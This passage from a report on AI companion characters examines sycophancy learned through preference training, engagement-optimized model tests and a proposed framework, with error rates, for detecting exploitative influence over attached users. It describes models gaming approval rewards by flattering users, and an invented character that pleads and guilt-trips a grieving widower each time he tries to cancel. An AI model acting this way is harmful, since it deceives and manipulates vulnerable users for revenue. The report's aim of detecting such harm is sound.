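Later work explains part of the mechanism and shows companies using related methods on real customers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on people's preferences can make a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that the software that scores replies learns to score agreement highly because people like it, and the model then learns to agree more. It adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what the user thinks. If so, making models more capable will not solve the problem by itself.

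Nie and colleagues give the clearest account of training for engagement at scale. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta compared eight new models with their predecessors in week-long tests on real users. Seven increased engagement, and the best increased use by 19.4% among people who used the characters at all. Most of the training reward came from paid annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. Users' own reactions played a smaller part because that data remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

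Meta screened its models for safety and tracked traits such as emoji use, preachiness and needless refusals. Nie and colleagues do not list dependence among their main measures, so their results do not show whether the characters exploited anyone. A company in that position knows precisely that people are staying longer but may know very little about why.

Zhu and colleagues at Slingshot replayed the openings of 1,500 real conversations with a simulated user. At each turn, a model produced four possible replies, and the system kept the one that scored highest on the goal they were testing. Selecting for a mixture of 26 signals, including insight, appreciation and returning to the app, raised the predicted chance that the user would come back by 1.54 percentage points. Selecting only for the user's agreement raised it almost as much, by 1.47 points.

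So flattery would have been nearly as good for business. Zhu and colleagues concluded that flattered users seemed less distressed because they were disclosing less, not because they felt better, since their messages were also shorter. Rewarding long messages, by contrast, drew out rumination and distress.

Slingshot released a model trained on the mixture and compared it with its existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back a week later was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new model, and its users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. Engagement and good conduct can therefore improve together. But users also agreed with the new model more often, and these measures do not show whether the working relationship was helpful or merely flattering. Nearly all the researchers work for Slingshot, so they have an interest in the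 more favorable interpretation.

None of these studies measured whether attached people paid more because a model had learned to exploit their attachment. A deployer could run that study now, since it already has the users, their messages and their payment records.

### What a deployer should have foreseen

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which examines chatbots as mental health support, suggests asking whether companies recognise sycophantic tendencies as foreseeable and treat them as a safety problem, rather than whether they intended them. This would put a company in a position close to that of a bank that has been put on inquiry, and what counts as foreseeable would depend on what the industry knows. In 2023, a deployer could plausibly have been surprised that a model trained on approval had learned to target dependent users. Surprise is much less plausible now that Williams and colleagues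 have published the experiment and Slingshot has shown that a company can check for related problems before release.

A small company that rents its model from a developer and has never trained one should still answer for the model's influence, because it can test what the model does when a user tries to cancel. This takes a few hundred simulated conversations and no access to the model's workings. The developer should answer for what only it could know, such as which reactions it rewarded in training. The widower should not have to work out which company made his character beg, since the two can divide responsibility by contract.

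Suppose the deployer tested the character for pleading, found none, and learned of the problem only when the widower complained. It should still refund him, less a fair price for the service, because it has no better claim to the rest than Angela had to the house. But it would be harsh to say the deployer exploited him. If it keeps the same character running the following month because sales are good, it can no longer use ignorance as an excuse with the next user.

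## Detection criteria and their error rates

Deployers and regulators need specific signs to look for when judging whether a character is exploiting its users. In People v. Brock (2006), a California appeal court held that the state's old definition of undue influence was too vague to support a criminal conviction, because it did not tell people which acts it prohibited. *Undue Influence Updated* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) reports that a man with a cognitive disorder lost $600,000 after Brock hounded him into signing cheques and asked him to keep the payments secret.

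### Six criteria

The six criteria proposed in the table are this report's own synthesis of the legal tests and the research on romance fraud and companion apps. Nobody has tested them on real users.

| Element | Observable sign | Where to find it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or attachment | The user follows the character's advice, or tries to leave and soon returns | Transcript; login and cancellation records | He often refuses what it asks, or spends weeks away without distress |
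| Susceptibility | Bereavement, isolation, or fear of losing the character | Transcript; any company document that sorts users by mood or risk | He has plenty of company, or the difficulty had passed before he paid |
| Tactic | Pleas, guilt or haste that appear when he refuses and stop when he gives in | Transcripts from many occasions; scripts and test results | The same words appear as often on ordinary nights, or he asked for them |
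| Outcome | A costly change in spending, time, friendships or plans that ordinary motives do not explain | Payment and usage records; what he says about his life | A pay rise, an anniversary, or the same change among similar users who never met the tactic |
| No independent check | He decides at once, inside the chat, with nobody else's view | Time stamps; the design of the sales screen | A plain offer outside the chat, a day's delay, or advice from someone with nothing to gain |
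| Benefit to another | Money, a renewal, or extra use that the company counts as success | Payment records; retention targets and revenue reports | The conduct earns nothing, or costs the company money |

The last column matters as much as the others because someone who reads a year of affectionate messages looking only for signs of exploitation will find some.

### The decision rule

Counting the criteria would be a mistake, because a user can meet most of them when nobody has treated him badly. Suppose a widower uses a well-run app. He meets four of the six criteria if he trusts his AI character, he is grieving, he makes his decisions alone at night, and a company earns money from him.

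A better rule has two levels:

1. The relationship calls for explanation if an attached user has suffered a costly outcome that ordinary motives do not explain, and whoever controls the system has benefited.
2. The influence is exploitative if, in addition, a tactic that worked through the attachment probably caused that outcome.

The first level is based on the presumption of undue influence. At this level, the deployer must produce its records but is not accused of anything. The second level requires evidence that the system used the user's attachment.

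Neither level requires susceptibility or the lack of an independent check, but both factors affect how strong the evidence is. A plea is more likely to have changed a decision if the user was newly bereaved, and less likely if he paid a week later after talking to his daughter.

California's statute is looser. Quinn and Heisler explain that a judge must consider all four of its factors but need not find that all four are present, and that no factor has more weight than another. That works in a courtroom, where both sides can give evidence about what the facts mean, but software that applied the statute to millions of accounts would have no witnesses to correct its mistakes.

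The rule is based on what the system did and who gained. It does not require that anyone intended the tactic, so it can apply to a model whose conduct nobody chose. Whether the deployer deserves blame also depends on what it knew.

Applying the rule requires the record of the whole relationship, because a character's plea when the user cancels means little until someone compares it with what the character writes at other times. Similarly, filters that looked for harmful text missed the romance-baiting conversations because almost every message in them was harmless by itself.

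Elder abuse investigators work the same way. SDSU's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023), written for California's adult protective services, says investigators "must examine entire relationship and how it changed". They find out how the person used to make gifts and important decisions, compare this with what happened after the suspected influencer arrived, and put the events on a timeline.

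A single message, such as a false warning that the character is about to be deleted, can still be wrong. But only the rest of the record can show that the user was attached, that the warning influenced him, and what he lost as a result.

### What existing instruments measure

Adult protective services are the American agencies that investigate abuse of older and dependent adults. In California they can use a five-page checklist, the *California Undue Influence Screening Tool (CUIST)* (2016), which has a page for each of the four factors in the state's elder abuse statute and a summary page. Staff tick signs such as "Isolated from others" or "Makes frequent/repeated requests that benefit the influencer" and write down examples. Each factor's page also has a box to tick if they find no signs. The form has no score or cut-off, and ends with suggested further steps, such as a medical evaluation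 or a call to the client's bank.

Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed the checklist through focus groups with 33 staff, a trial by 15, and interviews with six experts and administrators. This process made the checklist practical but did not measure how often it is right. In its manual, SDSU tells trainees that the checklist "is not validated" and that courts would probably not admit it as evidence.

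Validation is possible in this field. In *Cross-validation of the screening scale in an adult protective services sample*, Campbell, Gross and Lichtenberg (2019) tested the cut-off scores for a different scale, which screens financial decision-making, on 105 new cases. They concluded that the scale was useful for detecting financial exploitation.

AI researchers have built more quantitative instruments, though none of them measures exploitative relational influence. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) tested whether an AI agent would help one person manipulate another. They wrote 110 prompts, half written as if from would-be manipulators who wanted help with things like making an urgent request for money feel reasonable, and half as if from possible victims asking what to do.

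An agent running on a small local model gave harmful help in 69% of the manipulators' cases. A general safety instruction reduced this only to 60%. A filter designed for relationship harm reduced it to zero, but the filter blocked replies using scores from the same AI judge that then graded the results, so a zero was almost guaranteed. A second AI judge also found no harmful help after filtering, which is more informative.

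Tan and colleagues list the second judge's rate of harmful help for manipulators' prompts as 36%, about half the first judge's figure. However, several other percentages in the same rows, such as 48.2%, are impossible with the 55 manipulators' prompts but possible with all 110 prompts. If the rows cover all 110, the two judges' counts of harmful replies were close for the unfiltered agent (40 and 39) and further apart for the general safety instruction (20 and 34).

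People found harm hard to judge too. Three raters labelled 60 of the replies, and Tan and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.90 on whether the model had refused, but only 0.49 on whether it had given harmful help. These figures measure agreement among the raters, not how well the AI judge matched them.

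*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models respond to users who treat them as companions. Language models wrote its 368 prompts, based on 31 kinds of companionship behaviour that the researchers identified in Reddit posts, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. Another model, Qwen-3, then rated each reply for traits that reinforce companionship, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and for traits that maintain boundaries, such as directing the user to other people.

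Kaffee and colleagues found that all four models they tested reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Replies that presented the AI as better than human company were the rarest. Boundaries weakened when users seemed most vulnerable, though the pattern varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted being treated as a romantic partner more than the others did, but set few boundaries with users who disclosed distress.

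Their description of the method includes no comparison with human ratings. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the benchmark with three AI judges, and no two judges agreed in only about 1.57% of cases. If the judges had chosen at random among low, medium and high, that would have happened 22% of the time. Their ratings therefore depended on something in the replies, though the judges could still be making the same mistakes.

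If used to detect exploitation, the INTIMA benchmark would also flag some kind responses. "I'm here anytime" reinforces companionship, but it isn't exploitative unless someone takes advantage of the user's attachment. INTIMA includes no payments, cancellations or consequences, so it can measure how much a model encourages attachment but not what happens afterward.

In the largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. They also looked for four conditions that might make this more likely: attachment, dependence, vulnerability, and treating the AI as an authority.

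A small model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the remaining 110,233 from none to severe. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, and severe vulnerability in about 0.33%. About 4,150 conversations, or roughly 0.3%, contained moderate or severe attachment. Most of these users were attached to Claude rather than to a character they had invented for it, and they most often used it as a substitute therapist.

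Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, those with stronger attachment were more likely to contain signs that the user had actually been disempowered, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. The study cannot show that attachment was the cause. Its criteria also did not cover who benefited, so they could classify a user as severely disempowered when no one had exploited him.

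To check the larger model, Sharma and colleagues compared 350 of its ratings, from 50 conversations, with those of one human. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the right answer was "severe". The screening model also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

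| Instrument | What it measures | What the rater sees | Agreement with people | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California screening tool | Signs of undue influence over an adult | A whole relationship, through investigation | Not measured in its development | No error rates |
| *Agentic Relationship Harm* | Help given to a human manipulator | One reply, or a short staged exchange | Among three people, alpha of 0.49 for harmful help | Harmful help for 69% of manipulators' prompts |
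| *INTIMA* | Encouragement of companionship | One reply | None described | All four models encouraged more than they set limits |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Potential for disempowerment | One real conversation | 74% exact, 96% within one level | Severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% |

The California checklist comes closest to the six criteria because it covers the relationship, the influencer's power and the result. It is also the only one of the four with no published rates of any kind. The AI instruments could supply some of the evidence. For example, a version of *INTIMA* that compared replies to "goodnight" with replies to "I'm cancelling my subscription" would test for the tactic directly.

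### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a deployer has 100,000 users and its character is exploiting 100 of them. A test that reads the conversations for tactics flags 90% of the exploited users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 90 users who are being exploited and 999 who are not.

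The test flags 90 of the 100 exploited users and 999 (1%) of the other 99,900. Only 8% of the 1,089 users it flags are being exploited.

The deployer could then check whether each flagged user has had a harmful outcome that calls for explanation. Suppose 80% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones pass this test.

| Test | Exploited users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
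|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics only | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Tactics, then outcome | 72 | About 50 | 59% |
| The same, if 30% of false alarms pass the outcome test | 72 | About 300 | 19% |

The outcome test removes most of the false alarms, at the price of missing 28 exploited users where the first test missed 10.

The improvement to 59% depends on the 5% figure, which is probably too low. It assumes that users whom the first test wrongly flagged are no more likely than anyone else to have an unusual outcome. But the tests are not independent, because the same event can cause a false positive on both. A man who talks tearfully with his character in the week of his wedding anniversary may receive emotional replies that look like a tactic, and may also buy gifts that look like an unexplained outcome. If such cases raised the 5% to 30%, only 19% of the flags would be right.

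The deployer can reduce this problem by giving two reviewers separate evidence. One could see only the character's messages, and the other only the payments, without knowing the first reviewer's decision. The anniversary would still affect both records, so somebody would have to check for such shared causes before drawing a conclusion.

Repeating the test adds false alarms. If the deployer ran the tactics test every month and its errors were independent from month to month, the test would wrongly flag about 11% of the other users at least once in a year.

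Real screening tools have had worse error rates than the invented one. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined whether six questions about financial vulnerability, asked in 2018, predicted which Americans would report fraud in 2022. Of 304 people, 19 did. Treating the highest-scoring third as high risk gave a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 71%, and 13% of the people flagged reported fraud. Fraud was about sixty times as common in that sample as exploitation is in the invented example.

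Samples with many victims can make a tool look more useful than it would be in practice. *Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* describes a 17-item scale that would rank a randomly chosen exploited person above a non-exploited one 82% of the time. But 78 of the 242 people in that study were confirmed victims. If one in a thousand of a deployer's users were exploited, nearly all the flags from an equally good scale could be wrong.

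Screening tools also miss cases of mistreatment. *Measuring Utility of VASS Elder Mistreatment Screener* (Tuseth, Dong and Bergren, 2021) compared a ten-question screen with a detailed questionnaire given to 3,157 older Chinese Americans. The screen missed 365 of the 637 people who reported mistreatment on the questionnaire.

Measuring sensitivity requires a reliable list of true cases. Weissberger, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale*, name underreporting as an obstacle even for ordinary financial exploitation. Quinn and Heisler warn that people under undue influence often side with the influencer, so underreporting may be worse among attached users. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A deployer therefore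 could not rely on complaints to reveal exploitation or treat good ratings as proof of its absence.

Nobody knows how common exploitation is among companion users, and the rate affects how often a flag is correct. If 1,000 of the 100,000 users were exploited, 48% of the flags from the tactics test alone would be correct. A character that pleads with everyone who cancels could easily produce that many cases. The deployer would then do better to test the character than to search for individual victims.

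The right response to a flag depends on these odds. Accusing a company or alarming a user's family would be unfair when the evidence is wrong four times in ten. Repeating an offer on a plain page outside the chat would still be fair, because the 50 or so people who did not need that protection lose almost nothing.

### The widower in three versions

The criteria are easier to judge when applied to one person. In each of these invented cases, the same widower has talked to a character every night for six months.

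In the first, the app's character encourages him to visit his daughter, and when he asks about cancelling, the app explains how and lets him download his conversations. In the second, he tries to cancel four times. Each time the character writes that it is frightened of forgetting his wife, and he stays. In the third, he believes he is talking to "Elena", but a fraudster's bot writes her messages and then asks him for £4,000 to pay a hospital bill.

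| Element | Supportive app | App that pleads | Fraudster's bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or attachment | He enjoys its company and sometimes ignores its advice | He gives up cancelling within minutes, four times | He thinks Elena loves him |
| Susceptibility | Grief | Grief, and fear for his wife's memory | Grief and loneliness |
| Tactic | None found | Pleas at all four cancellations and on none of 180 ordinary nights | A false emergency, and coldness when he hesitates |
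| Outcome | £15 a month, as he planned | £60 for four months he had tried not to buy | £4,000 gone |
| Independent check | A plain page and a talk with his daughter | The character replies before he can confirm | Elena suggests keeping money matters private |
| Benefit to another | Subscription income | Four renewals | The fraudster keeps the money |
| Result | No finding | Exploitative | Exploitative |

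A careless test would wrongly flag the supportive app, because its character is warm, its user is a lonely widower, and its owner makes money every month. *INTIMA* might well rate it as strongly reinforcing companionship. But under the decision rule the app does not even call for explanation, because the widower planned everything that has happened to him.

The pleading app is a harder case. The widower received four months of conversation for his £60, and he may say he is glad he stayed. He is worse off compared with where he would have been if the app had let him cancel without pleading. But if he would have subscribed again a week after cancelling, the deployer could fairly argue that he wanted the service all along.

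The pattern could also have an innocent explanation. He may have been upset whenever he cancelled, and the model may write emotional replies to anyone who is upset. The auditor should therefore compare the cancellations with ordinary goodnights and with other evenings when he was upset. If the character consoled him on those evenings and begged only when he was leaving, his mood would not explain the pleas.

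The fraudster's bot eventually meets every criterion, but late. Until Elena asks for money, there is no costly outcome or benefit, so the rule doesn't flag the bot during the months when a warning would help most. The evidence is also split between the model's supplier, which has the messages, and the widower's bank, which has the payment record.

Sharma and colleagues' pipeline would probably miss this case too. It removes conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, because the researchers did not think an AI should empower such a user. In this fraud the user is the fraudster, and the person he harms takes no part in the conversation with the model.

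### Likely false alarms

A bereaved man's therapist could meet several of the criteria. He is attached to her, tells her things he tells nobody else, and pays her every week. When he says he wants to stop, she may suggest one more session to talk about it, which resembles an AI companion's plea for a user to stay.

The therapist's suggestion gives the patient a reason he can weigh, and she accepts his answer if he still wants to stop. She may also have been preparing him to manage without her. An auditor who saw only her message asking for another session, and not the rest of the therapy, could not know these things. A therapist who found a new crisis each time a patient tried to leave would deserve the same suspicion as an app that did so.

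A devoted friend can look more suspicious than a therapist, because friends receive large gifts. Quinn and Heisler use two such cases in training. Mr. L., 81 and mentally sharp, leaves everything in his will to the carer who has been his only social support for two years. His niece, who lives in another state, is certain someone has manipulated him. Mrs. C., 75, has never been generous and dislikes boats, but shortly after her husband's death she gives her neighbours $14,000 for a boat.

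Neither case meets the second level of the rule, since nothing in the facts shows a tactic. Mr. L.'s will may not even meet the first, because gratitude is an ordinary motive and there is no sign of an earlier plan to leave his property to his niece. Mrs. C.'s gift calls for explanation because it was out of character and came when she was newly bereaved. The neighbours may have done nothing more than sit with her every evening since the funeral, so an investigator would want to know who first mentioned the boat, and whether the neighbours had become kinder just before she paid or colder when she hesitated.

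A filter can also wrongly block replies to people who ask for help. In one prompt that Tan and colleagues tested, a user whose chat partner had told them that nobody else understood them asked whether this was manipulative. The model explained the danger correctly. When the researchers stopped giving the filter information about which prompts came from victims, it blocked the explanation because the reply discussed the language that the filter was built to detect.

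Fiction causes similar mistakes. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treated the AI as their master, but their classifier also flagged users who had told the AI to call them "Master". A companion app would have many such users, along with others who had chosen jealous characters for the drama.

### What only the deployer can show

A transcript is good evidence of what the character wrote, what it had learned about the user, and what the user said he would do. It can show the character's plea and the user's change of mind two minutes later. It may also contain evidence against exploitation, such as the user laughing at the plea and logging off anyway.

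The transcript of a single conversation usually cannot show what a user paid, or whether he returned to the cancellation page the next day. A user who never mentions money may be spending a lot. Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so they would learn that someone had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it only if he said so in the same chat.

Outside auditors can fill part of the gap by posing as users, as researchers did when they measured how companion apps respond to a goodbye. They can press "cancel" two hundred times and count how often the character pleads with them to stay. But the auditors aren't attached to the character, so the count measures only how it behaves, not whether its pleas change what attached users decide.

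Only the deployer can easily test whether the plea works through attachment. It could randomly withhold the plea from some of the users who cancel and check whether the plea has a larger effect on people who have used the app for a year than on new users. A larger effect would be evidence of this, but not conclusive evidence, since long-standing users differ from new ones in other ways too.

The company's documents can provide evidence of benefit and knowledge. A retention target shows that someone at the company counted longer use as success, but nearly every subscription business has one. If the company decided to keep pleas that it knew reduced cancellations, that would be much stronger evidence. If it decided to remove them despite the lost revenue, that would count in its favour.

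If a deployer has not run such an experiment or refuses to share it, an auditor should stop at the first level of the rule and report that the outcome needs an explanation, which the company has not given. The company's silence does not prove that it used a tactic, but treating it as evidence of innocence would reward companies for keeping poor records.

### The privacy cost of looking

Judging the whole relationship requires a person or software to read the full record of it. The widower's record includes his wife's last months, his quarrels with his daughter and whatever else he has confided to the character. A false alarm could expose all of this to a stranger, and in the invented example the tactics test alone would raise 999 false alarms to find 90 people.

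Sharma and colleagues show that researchers can learn a good deal with less intrusion. Software classified the conversations, and the researchers read summaries of groups of similar cases instead of individual chats. As a result, they could not follow one person over time. The six criteria require both that kind of tracking and payment records, so a deployer could not apply them to an individual with the same degree of privacy.

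It can still limit what it reads. It should run the outcome test first, because payment records are less intimate than conversations. If the errors of the two tests were independent, the outcome test would flag about 5,075 of the 100,000 users, and the software would read only those users' conversations. The result would be the same 72 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. However, this order would miss users whose losses do not appear in payment records, such as the man who has stopped seeing his friends.

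The tactics test could also start with the character's messages around cancellations and purchases, and a random sample from other nights for comparison. These messages would reveal much less than a full transcript, although the character may well repeat what the widower told it about his wife. The decision rule does not require susceptibility, so nobody would need to compile a list of lonely users that the company could misuse.

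A human reviewer should normally read the conversations only with the user's permission. Some exploited users will refuse out of embarrassment or loyalty to the character, but the deployer can still change how the character behaves without reading any further. The widower should also be able to start the process himself by downloading his conversations and payment records and giving them to an adviser chosen by him, not the company.
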